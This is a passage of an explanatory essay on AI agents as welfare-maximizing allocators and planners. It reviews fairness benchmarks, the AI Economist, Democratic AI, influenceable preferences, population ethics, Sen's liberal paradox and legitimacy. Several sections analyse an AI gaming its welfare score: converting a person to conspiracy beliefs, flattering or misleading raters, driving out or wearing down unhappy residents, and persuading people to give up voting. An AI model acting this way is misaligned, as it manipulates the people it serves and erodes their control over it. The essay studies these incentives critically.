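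3. If the answer is wrong, the mayor can give the task to someone else, up to a fixed number of attempts. Then the next task arrives.
4. After every attempt, the mayor sees each worker's record and the current efficiency and inequality.

The 63 runs, which Shi and colleagues call task flows, each have 50 tasks and take roughly 100 assignments. The same workers tend to do well on every task in a run, so the mayor always has to choose between relying on the best workers and sharing out the work.

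The score is a product:

score = fairness × efficiency = (1 − Gini coefficient of tasks received) × (correct answers / cost)

The cost of an answer is its length divided by the speed at which the worker produces text.

The Gini coefficient is the average difference between the amounts two randomly drawn people have, divided by twice the average amount. For budget X in the town with three residents, the average difference is 3.56 (drawing the same resident twice counts as a difference of 0) and the average utility is 6.33, so the coefficient is 0.28. If k of the 12 workers share all the tasks equally, the coefficient is 1 − k/12, so fairness is k/12.

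### Results for 20 models

Shi and colleagues compared the models with four simple rules. The table shows the rules along with the best and worst models.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the worker with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Choose among the few most efficient workers | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
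| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Choose among the six most efficient workers | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

(The scores differ slightly from the products of the other two columns, presumably because Shi and colleagues multiplied within each run before averaging.)

Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models, and the fairness rule and the efficiency rule each beat all 20. The models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The final version of the paper (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) still covered 20 models.

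Skill at conversation did not predict a good score. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, but came 13th and 19th here. One reason seems to be that models with high Arena ranks relied too heavily on the workers' initial test results. The number of tasks that Grok 4 gave each worker correlated at 0.88 with those results but only 0.26 with the worker's efficiency during the run. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76.

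Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that they put productivity ahead of equality. Poor allocation explains the scores at least as well. GPT-5-High's allocations were far less equal than the fairness rule's and only slightly more efficient. Grok 4, with a fairness of 0.619 and an efficiency of 34.93, did worse than that rule on both measures. The mayor is also told to assign work "fairly and efficiently" without being given the scoring formula, so a model may lose points by balancing the two goals differently from the formula.

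### Shorter answers and social pressure

Shi and colleagues also limited how much the mayor could write before each choice. They report that models became more utilitarian, with lower fairness and higher efficiency. Their detailed figures, which appear under the wrong column headings, support only the drop in fairness. When nine models had to give their reasons in a single sentence, fairness fell for eight of them, but efficiency rose for five and fell for four. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and its efficiency from 69 to 47.

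Another test added one of four kinds of pressure to the prompt for ten of the models. Promising rewards for equal distributions and threatening penalties for unequal ones each raised fairness by 0.08 on average. Appeals to social norms or to the value of fairness raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. Efficiency usually fell. Under threats, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70, while its efficiency fell from 72 to 53.

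Some of this is desirable, because a town that wants more equality should be able to ask for it. But it also gives whoever writes the prompt a say in who gets the work.

### What the score measures

The benchmark measures a worker's welfare by the number of tasks it receives. The workers are language models, and nobody asked them or anyone else what they prefer. More tasks count as better only because the prompt attaches a commission to them. A person might well prefer fewer tasks, or care more about which ones they get.

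Efficiency measures what the town gets for its money, which isn't anyone's welfare either. "Utilitarian" is therefore a misleading label, since a utilitarian would maximize the sum of the workers' utilities. If each worker's utility is the number of tasks they receive and the number of assignments is fixed, that sum is the same however the mayor divides the work. Every power mean with q below 1 would then favour equal shares, however much efficiency the project lost.

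This product multiplies equality in one quantity by productivity in another, and it doesn't follow from any of the axioms behind the usual welfare functions. Shi and colleagues chose it so that an allocator could not score well by pursuing one goal at the complete expense of the other. But the two highest scores went to rules that favored one goal, and the rule they designed as a compromise scored lowest.

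Part of the explanation is that efficiency has cost in the denominator, so the score equals fairness divided by the cost per correct answer. Suppose a mayor gets half its correct answers by following the fairness rule and half by following the efficiency rule, and both rules succeed equally often:

- Fairness is about halfway between 0.959 and 0.250, or 0.60.
- The cost per correct answer is halfway between 1/38.90 and 1/122.19, which gives an efficiency of 59.
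- The product is about 36. The same multiplication gives 37 for the pure fairness rule and 31 for the pure efficiency rule.

Mixing these two rules in other proportions also gives a score between 31 and 37, so no mix beats the better rule. If efficiency were instead halfway between 38.90 and 122.19, the mixed mayor would score 49, well above either rule alone. A benchmark meant to reward balance needs a formula that gives balanced allocations higher scores.

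### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used a similar-looking product to design taxes. In its simulation, four workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. The workers learn by trial and error to maximize their own utility, which rises with coins and falls with effort. At the same time, a planner learns to set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

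The planner maximizes equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 minus a normalized Gini coefficient. The normalization multiplies the ordinary coefficient by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers, so that equality is 0 when one worker owns everything.

This product has a better foundation than the benchmark's because both factors concern the same quantity. Multiplying it out gives a member of the Gini family of welfare functions, which weight people by rank. For four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. An extra coin for the richest worker therefore adds nothing to social welfare, which is a strong ethical position.

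The normalisation has a large effect in small groups. The formula gives budget Z the highest score for the town's utilities, 12, while X and Y each score 11. With the ordinary Gini coefficient, X scores highest at 13.7, followed by Y at 12.7 and Z at 12.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which calculates tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly earnings respond to taxation. The learned taxes scored 16 percent higher. They had a higher top rate and larger subsidies for low earners, and they still did well when workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods.

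But the planner's formula leaves out effort, which lowers the simulated workers' utility. A tax that made everyone work harder could raise the score while making them all worse off. A second paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (2021), also scored taxes by the sum of the workers' utilities, which counts effort. In one layout of the simulated world, the learned taxes beat the Saez formula on this measure by over 8 percent with four workers and 2 percent with ten. On equality times productivity, the gains were over 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten.

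Zheng and colleagues also had people play the game online for real money. The learned tax balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula, losing its earlier 16 percent advantage, but did better on a measure that gives poorer people more weight. These results are based on what participants earned and don't show whether they approved of the tax. In another paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the researchers write that they do not endorse using their learned policies for actual policymaking.

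More recent projects use language models as planners. In *TaxAgent* (2025), the planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including the Saez formula. *LLM Economist* (2025) gives each simulated worker a written biography, so an entrepreneur may resent redistribution while a public servant accepts moderate tax rates. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model tests its ideas in a simulated economy before choosing taxes. When told to maximize welfare, the model chose higher and more progressive income taxes. Welfare in the final year rose by 34 percent, but hours worked fell by 12 percent and GDP by 11 percent, so a planner that measured success in coins could easily have rejected the policy.

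### Democratic AI

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) avoided having to choose a welfare function themselves by letting people vote. Four players play ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the others each receive between 2 and 10. Every player decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a redistribution rule determines how much each player gets back.

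Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players, and tested that rule on new human players. Each player tried two rules and voted for one. A rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

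| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximize their earnings | 57.2% |
| Decisions by human referees, who earned £2 per vote | 63.3% |

The AI's rule resembles the third rival in the table, which favours players who contribute a large share of a small starting amount. But the AI's rule returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. When the starting amounts were most unequal, the AI's rule got only 47.4 percent of the votes against that rival, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

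Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that people endorsed the outcome. But Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority". In their game, the richest player can limit this risk by withholding contributions, which a minority in real life may not be able to do. The rule trained on earnings-maximizing players paid out mainly to the three poorer ones, and it failed because the richest player stopped contributing and everyone lost. The town's third resident has nothing to withhold, so a majority would still choose X. Koster and colleagues also say their results do not support "AI government", and they want elected representatives to keep control of implementing policy.

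Asking a language model what people would accept could save the expense of collecting thousands of votes. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models' answers match people's, using a story about four pirates who divide ten pieces of treasure. Models and 150 people judged the same shares from the point of view of the pirate who received them. The models' answers matched the people's in 55 to 67 percent of cases. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the test, reached 61 percent and did worse than the much smaller Phi-4. The models also applied stricter standards of fairness than people did and, unlike people, almost never agreed to a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off.

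### Later tests of models as allocators

Another way to test an allocator is to give it everyone's utilities as numbers. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked three models from 2024 to divide indivisible goods "fairly". On average, the models achieved 92 to 94 percent of the highest possible total utility. A rule that maximizes the product of utilities, or equivalently their geometric mean, achieved 86 percent.

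The models did much worse on envy. A division is envy-free up to one good if nobody would prefer another person's goods to their own once one item is removed from the other person's goods. The product rule always met this standard, but the models averaged only 17 to 36 percent of the required level. The recipients here have explicit utilities, unlike the workers in Shi and colleagues' benchmark, so these results are better evidence that models favour the total. Cookson and colleagues found that the best way to get a particular kind of fairness is to state it as a mathematical goal and leave out the word "fair", because the word leads models to mix in other definitions of fairness.

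These ideas may not be stable enough to describe with a single q. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) had four models choose between outcomes that harm different groups, and narrowed down which power mean of the harms best fitted the answers, usually in ten questions or fewer. In a disaster relief scenario, the fitted power mean was close to the average when the search started there, and more egalitarian when the search started from the harm to the worst-off group. A town that measured its agent's q this way would therefore get a value that depends partly on the first question it asked.

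The format of a test can reverse its result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 requests for financial help. The models favoured ethnic minorities when rating people one at a time, but disadvantaged some of these groups when ranking people side by side. The biases were small overall, but they were several times larger when the purpose of the test was hidden than when the requests visibly differed only in the applicants' names. When only the names differed, the models mostly split the money equally. An agent that looks impartial in an obvious test may therefore be less impartial in use.

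*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested newer models and comes closest to measuring a welfare shortfall. In one set of 25 scenarios, between 4 and 16 simulated researchers want to run jobs on a shared computing budget that is too small to run every job. The researchers describe their deadlines and what happens if a job fails, and the agent has to infer which jobs matter most. Paliskara and colleagues gave each job a value and calculated the highest attainable total exactly.

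A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all the users reached 64 percent of this total, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 32 percent. When each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other, the figures fell to 30 percent for Opus 5 and 12 percent for Sonnet 5. In a simpler task, in which four users compete to get their code merged before a deadline, a single agent reached 92 percent with Opus 5 and 93 percent with Sonnet 5.

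Paliskara and colleagues report how evenly the users fared as a separate figure instead of multiplying it into the score, so readers can decide how much weight to give equality. But the scenario designers set the values of the jobs, and no real users judged the results.

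## What the definitions assume fixed and what they leave out

The welfare shortfall compares policies for one group of people whose preferences never change. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume this because an agent could not otherwise predict how satisfied people will be with a state ten years from now. They acknowledge that preferences change and that it is unclear how to model this. But budgets affect what people want and who lives in a town, so an agent may be able to score better by changing the residents or their preferences instead of their circumstances.

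### Preferences that respond to decisions

*Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) uses a Markov decision process to model decisions that change what people want. Its running example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group whose staff pick one cause after another to campaign for. Each campaign shifts how the members rank the causes. A state in the model is the list of everyone's current rankings, and an action is the choice of a cause. A person's next ranking depends, with some randomness, on their current ranking and the chosen cause. A policy therefore picks a cause for every possible combination of rankings, as a voting rule does.

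Three causes can be ranked in six ways, so 100 members can have more than 10⁷⁷ combinations of rankings. Parkes and Procaccia make the problem manageable by assuming that there are only a few types of members, and that members of the same type change their minds in the same way. A state then only has to include how many members of each type hold each ranking. For 100 members of a single type, this leaves about 97 million states.

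The designer chooses the reward, such as one point whenever the cause the group backs beats every other in a majority vote. But the policy that collects the most reward may treat the members badly. In a month when no cause beats all the others, the group earns nothing whichever cause it backs. It may then back a cause that every member ranks below some other one, because doing so is likely to unite them later. Parkes and Procaccia therefore look for the best policy among those that meet chosen conditions, such as never picking a cause that everyone ranks below another.

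A condition like this does not stop a policy from steering people towards opinions that are easy to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the incentive to do this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first rates the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates further exposure at +100. If the score uses his preferences at each moment, any system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

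The same thing can happen in the town. Suppose the town measures welfare by its worst-off resident, so that Z is the best budget, and the third resident gets used to life without a bus. After a year under X, this resident rates X at 6 instead of 1, while all other ratings stay the same. The table shows the discounted welfare of two policies, depending on which of the third resident's preferences count.

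| Preferences that count | Always X | Always Z |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 10 | 40 |
| Those in each year | 55 | 40 |
| Those at the end | 60 | 40 |

An agent that always picks X has a shortfall of 30 by the first standard and zero by the other two. Which standard is right depends on facts that are not in the table. The later rating seems the better guide if the third resident took up cycling and enjoys it, but the earlier one seems better if the resident gave up hope of a bus. Carroll and colleagues likewise find in their own examples that an agent's influence can look sinister or welcome depending on the story behind the same numbers, so the mathematics alone cannot identify the right standard.

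Each way of choosing has its own failures:

- Initial preferences can trap people. If Bob is a believer when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will draw him back if he drifts away. They can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.
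- Final preferences give an agent a free hand, because nothing the person wanted earlier counts. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models resembles this standard, since people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then gain by flattering or misleading them.
- Informed preferences are those people would have if they knew more and thought more carefully. This helps if the third resident dislikes X only because of a false rumour about the road. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that values also change through drift, deliberate choice or adaptation to oppressive conditions. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones.

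Informed preferences also cost the most in measurability, because nobody can survey people about what they would say if they were wiser.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious standard, under which a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as inaction when judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In several of their examples, only inaction meets this standard. It would be even harder to apply to an agent that sets budgets, because a government has no neutral form of inaction to compare with.

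Planning less far ahead sometimes removes a bad incentive. In the town, the agent gains from wearing down the third resident only if γ is above 0.6. But clickbait pleases a reader now and erodes their trust later, so in that case the short-sighted system has the bad incentive.

One could include everyone's preferences in the description of the state, as Parkes and Procaccia do. If people then rate each state by the preferences they have in it, the second row of the table applies, and the agent is rewarded for wearing people down. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner is closer to the first row, because it asks today's citizens to rate imagined futures. If they answer by their present preferences, the agent has no reason to change those preferences. But it would still make accidental changes permanent. Once the third resident rates X at 6, for whatever reason, next year's survey leads the agent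 to pick X from then on.

### When the number of people changes

For a fixed group of people, the total and the average always rank options the same way, but they can disagree when the number of people changes. Suppose three residents have a utility of 6 each and a fourth arrives with a utility of 5, without affecting the others. The total rises from 18 to 23, but the average falls from 6 to 5.75. Every other power mean except the maximum also falls.

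An agent could exploit this. If the third resident moved away because of budget X, the average under X would rise from 6.33 to 9 and the minimum from 1 to 9. Driving out the unhappiest resident would improve the agent's score even on the minimum, which is meant to protect that person. The total would fall from 19 to 18, but only because of where the scale starts. If every rating were 2 points lower, the total would rise from 13 to 14.

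A person who moves away still has welfare that could be counted. Births are harder to handle because the person doesn't exist in one of the outcomes. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main ways of ranking populations of different sizes. The table applies three of them to the fourth resident, treating this person as a newborn. Zero marks the point where a life becomes worth living, and the critical level is set at 3.

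| Rule | Adding a person at 5 to three people at 6 | An implication that many people reject |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Better (18 to 23) | For any happy population, some huge population of lives barely worth living is better. |
| Average | Worse (6 to 5.75) | Adding one person at −1 is better than adding ten at 3. |
| Total of each person's utility minus the critical level | Better (9 to 11) | Adding one person at −1 is better than adding ten at 2. |

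Many people think that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Greaves reports an objection by the philosopher John Broome to one version of this view. If adding a person at wellbeing level 5 and adding the same person at level 9 were each exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good, but the person is better off at level 9.

Several theorems show that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition in a short list of plausible ones, so whoever defines the welfare measure has to accept at least one implausible result. This hardly matters for one year's road budget, but it matters a great deal for an agent that decides on housing, health care or child benefits over several decades, because those decisions affect who is born.

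### Who counts at all

Someone has to decide which people to include before taking an average. Suppose the third resident actually lives in the next village and only commutes through the town. If the town leaves this person out, X gives the other two 9 each, Y gives them 8 and 5, and Z gives them 4 each. X is then best for every value of q, so once the town excludes the worst-off person, the choice no longer depends on how much weight the worst-off receive. The anonymity condition does not prevent this, since it requires equal treatment only among the people on the list.

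Existing practice gives no neutral list of who counts as a member of society. A voter register leaves out children, who use schools and buses and will live longest with the public debt. It also leaves out most foreigners, although one country's tariffs and emissions affect people in others. An agent could include either group, but young children cannot rate a budget, and a government would struggle to survey a random sample of everyone its trade policy affects.

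Future people cannot answer a survey, but Greaves shows that ignoring them leads to an absurd conclusion. If only present people matter, then two futures with equally many people, none of whom is alive today, are equally good even if everyone is blissful in one and in agony in the other. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's fixed population avoids this problem only by assuming that the same people live forever.

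Comparing utilities is hardest for animals. They show preferences through behaviour, but nobody knows how to place a hen's utility on the same scale as a commuter's. If each animal had the same weight as a person, farm animals would dominate the average in many countries, and if animals had no weight, any amount of their suffering would be ignored. In each of these cases, utility has to be estimated with a proxy, and the guarantee then applies to welfare as measured by that proxy.

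### The liberal paradox

Even if the town has settled whose preferences count, and those preferences never change, adding them up can conflict with personal freedom. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the example of whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Society should leave that to you, even if most people want you to sleep on your back. A very weak form of this principle, minimal liberalism, requires only that at least two people each have some pair of outcomes on which society follows their preference, whatever anybody else wants. Sen proved that even this is incompatible with two of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, namely that the rule works for all possible preferences (unrestricted domain) and follows unanimous ones (weak Pareto).

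The standard example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more to make Prude read it. The table uses invented utilities that fit these preferences.

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd | Average |
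|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads the book | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Lewd reads the book | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Nobody reads it | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. What Lewd reads is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads" has to rank above "nobody reads".
2. What Prude reads is Prude's business, so "nobody reads" has to rank above "Prude reads".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by weak Pareto it has to rank higher.

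Every outcome now ranks below another, so no best choice exists. Lecture slides on the theorem, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), show that each person needs to be able to insist on their preference between two outcomes in only one direction, and the example uses no more than that.

The conflict between weak Pareto and minimal liberalism remains even when utilities can be compared between people, although such comparisons offer a way around Arrow's theorem. The three steps use only the order of each person's preferences, so they still hold when the utilities carry more information. A power mean works for any utilities and satisfies weak Pareto, so it must violate minimal liberalism. In this example, "Prude reads" has the highest welfare for every finite q and also under the minimum. An agent with no shortfall would therefore make Prude read the book.

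One response is to ignore nosy preferences, which are preferences about other people's private lives. This works in principle, but a person's rating of a whole state does not show how much of the rating comes from nosiness. If Prude gives "Lewd reads" a 1, the agent would have to find out why. Another response, suggested by Allan Gibbard, is to let people trade their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promises not to, which gives both of them what they prefer. This is very different from an agent ordering Prude to read it, because Prude has consented, although the utilities may be identical.

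The conflict does not depend on Sen's account of freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account, in which people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this account faces a version of the same paradox, and that restricting the preferences people may have does not easily resolve it. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung showed the conflict can persist even if people understand and describe the same events differently.

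### Decisions with equal utilities

A list of utilities leaves out what people have done, as well as their rights. Suppose one of two neighbours has robbed the other, and a court can leave them with utilities of 8 and 4 or of 4 and 8. Social welfare is the same either way for every q, because a power mean does not depend on who has which utility, but most people would want to know which neighbour was the thief before choosing.

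Greaves notes that population ethicists usually set desert aside by comparing only cases in which people get what they deserve to the same extent. This is sensible when studying one question at a time, but an agent that sets fines or compensation cannot set desert aside, because its decisions determine whether people get what they deserve.

The definitions also leave out how a decision is made. Suppose the town adopts Y after a public meeting in which all three residents speak and vote. In a second town with identical residents, an agent imposes Y without asking anyone. If the residents' utilities are 8, 5 and 3 in both towns, the two decisions have the same welfare and the same shortfall.

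### Competence and the right to rule

Whether that is a defect depends on what political procedures are for. On an instrumental view, a way of governing is justified by its results. The argument for giving power to whoever governs best is at least as old as Plato, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer offer a modern version, arguing that a verified agent could use far more information than a parliament. If the agent reliably produced better budgets, then on this view a vote would have no value of its own, and insisting on one would make people worse off.

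The main objection is that knowing what is best for people does not give anyone the right to impose it on them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from one to the other the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation you need and still has to ask you first. Arguments of this kind make legitimacy, meaning the right to rule, depend on at least one of the following:

- Consent. The people under the agent's power have agreed to it. It is not enough that they would have agreed if they had understood its benefits.
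- Contestation. People can challenge a decision and get a hearing that could change it.
- Accountability. Someone has to explain the decision and can lose their position over it. An agent has no career to lose, so a person would have to answer for it.

An instrumentalist can accept much of this. Contestation exposes mistakes, for example when a survey misses the third resident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the people most exposed to a harm tend to know most about it. Accountability discourages abuse. 𝒲 would reflect these benefits if the world model predicted them, and an instrumentalist would keep the procedures as long as they improved outcomes.

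The main disagreement is about what to do when having a vote no longer improves outcomes. On a strictly instrumental view, the town should permanently give up its vote in return for 0.01 points a year, which few people would accept. Counting residents' dislike of losing their vote as part of their utilities does not fully answer this objection. Some residents may not mind, perhaps because they have never had a vote, and it would be strange if their indifference made it legitimate to rule over them.

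A more immediate problem with the instrumental argument is that it assumes the town already knows what "better" means. An agent can be excellent at finding the best budget for a given q and list of people, but this skill gives it no special claim to choose q or the list. Residents who disagree about q disagree about how to treat one another, and a more accurate world model would not settle that disagreement. So even someone who cares only about results needs an acceptable procedure for choosing a standard for judging them.

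### Doubts about preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject preferences as the target of alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence about what people care about, and an AI system should not treat them as the goal. Their criticisms affect several parts of the welfare shortfall.

Preferences may be incomplete. A resident may be unable to say whether a faster road is worth the loss of an old wood, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent resident would choose the road if it came with one extra euro, but a resident torn between the two would usually still be torn. Debreu's theorem requires complete preferences, so it does not provide a utility function for this resident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, among other things, representing such preferences by intervals instead of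 single numbers. The shortfall would then also be a range, as it is when the exchange rate between people's utilities is uncertain.

Answers also depend on the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but the same people might say no if asked whether such a model should exist, taking law and morality into account. Adding up the first set of answers measures enjoyment, not whether people think the model should exist. A survey that asks residents to rate a budget could elicit either kind of answer, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition does not specify which kind to use.

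Utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but includes no test of whether they are acceptable, and some preferences may deserve little weight. If most of the people who label training data are not bothered by sexually demeaning images, a system that learns from the majority will harm the people the images demean.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject building one powerful system to maximize everyone's combined preferences. They argue that the calculation is intractable, that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial system, and that the attempt would concentrate enormous power. They would rather have many systems, each following norms that the affected people have negotiated for its role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. Where systems exercise power over people, the norms should also be legitimate and justifiable to each person.

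For the town, a norm such as "every district keeps a daily bus" is easy to understand and check, and the third resident has an obvious reason to demand it. But norms do not rank two agents that both comply, even if one wastes half the budget. People may also fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that systems can follow norms people would agree to, and that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on a scale for ranking all outcomes. The second point is plausible, but the first brings back the difficulty with informed preferences, because someone has to work out what people would agree to, which nobody can observe.

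### Three ways to repair the definition

One way to answer these objections while keeping the welfare shortfall is to include the procedure in the description of the state. "Y after a vote" and "Y by order of the agent" are then different states, which residents can rate differently. If each resident rates "Y by order of the agent" 1 point lower, an agent that imposes Y every year loses 10 points of discounted average welfare.

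Recording how each decision came about as part of the state keeps the measure a single number, but makes that number harder to obtain because it multiplies the states that people must rate and the world model must predict. The procedure also counts only as much as people like it. If a majority enjoyed seeing a minority silenced, silencing that minority would score higher. An agent could also improve its own score by persuading residents that voting is a nuisance.

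Another way is to treat rights as constraints, so that no gain in welfare can justify violating them. The agent then looks for the best policy among those that respect the constraints, as Parkes and Procaccia do with conditions from social choice theory. These constraints can lower welfare, as the example of the book shows. If Prude may refuse to read it and Lewd may read it, Lewd reads it, and average utility is 3.5 instead of 7. Both are worse off than if Prude had read it, which is the conflict Sen identified.

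How well this works depends on the kind of right. A ban on certain actions in certain states only shortens the agent's list of options, and the shortfall remains well defined as long as at least one option is left. Parkes and Procaccia call such conditions local. Other conditions, such as a rule that no single person always gets their way, depend on the policy as a whole. For these, their method finds a policy that is best from one given starting state, whereas a probably approximately aligned policy has to be close to the best from every state. A right to a hearing every five years would also require a record of past hearings. Because the agent can't predict the effects of its actions with certainty, someone has to decide how large a risk of violating a right is acceptable.

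The remaining option is to limit what the definition claims. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's agent can take only actions that people have delegated to it. A town could keep elections, courts and the choice of q for itself and let the agent divide only the road budget. If the residents delegate by a fair procedure and can take the power back, the agent's authority comes from them, and the shortfall only has to measure how well the agent divides the budget.

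This reduces measurability the least, since the formula stays the same, and it seems the most defensible of the three. But the town then cannot use the shortfall to judge whether it was right to delegate. Even an agent that controls only the road budget can make it harder for one district to reach the polling station, encourage people to move away, or accustom them to living without a bus. The town would need to forbid such uses of the budget explicitly and check for them separately, because the shortfall can be small even when they occur.
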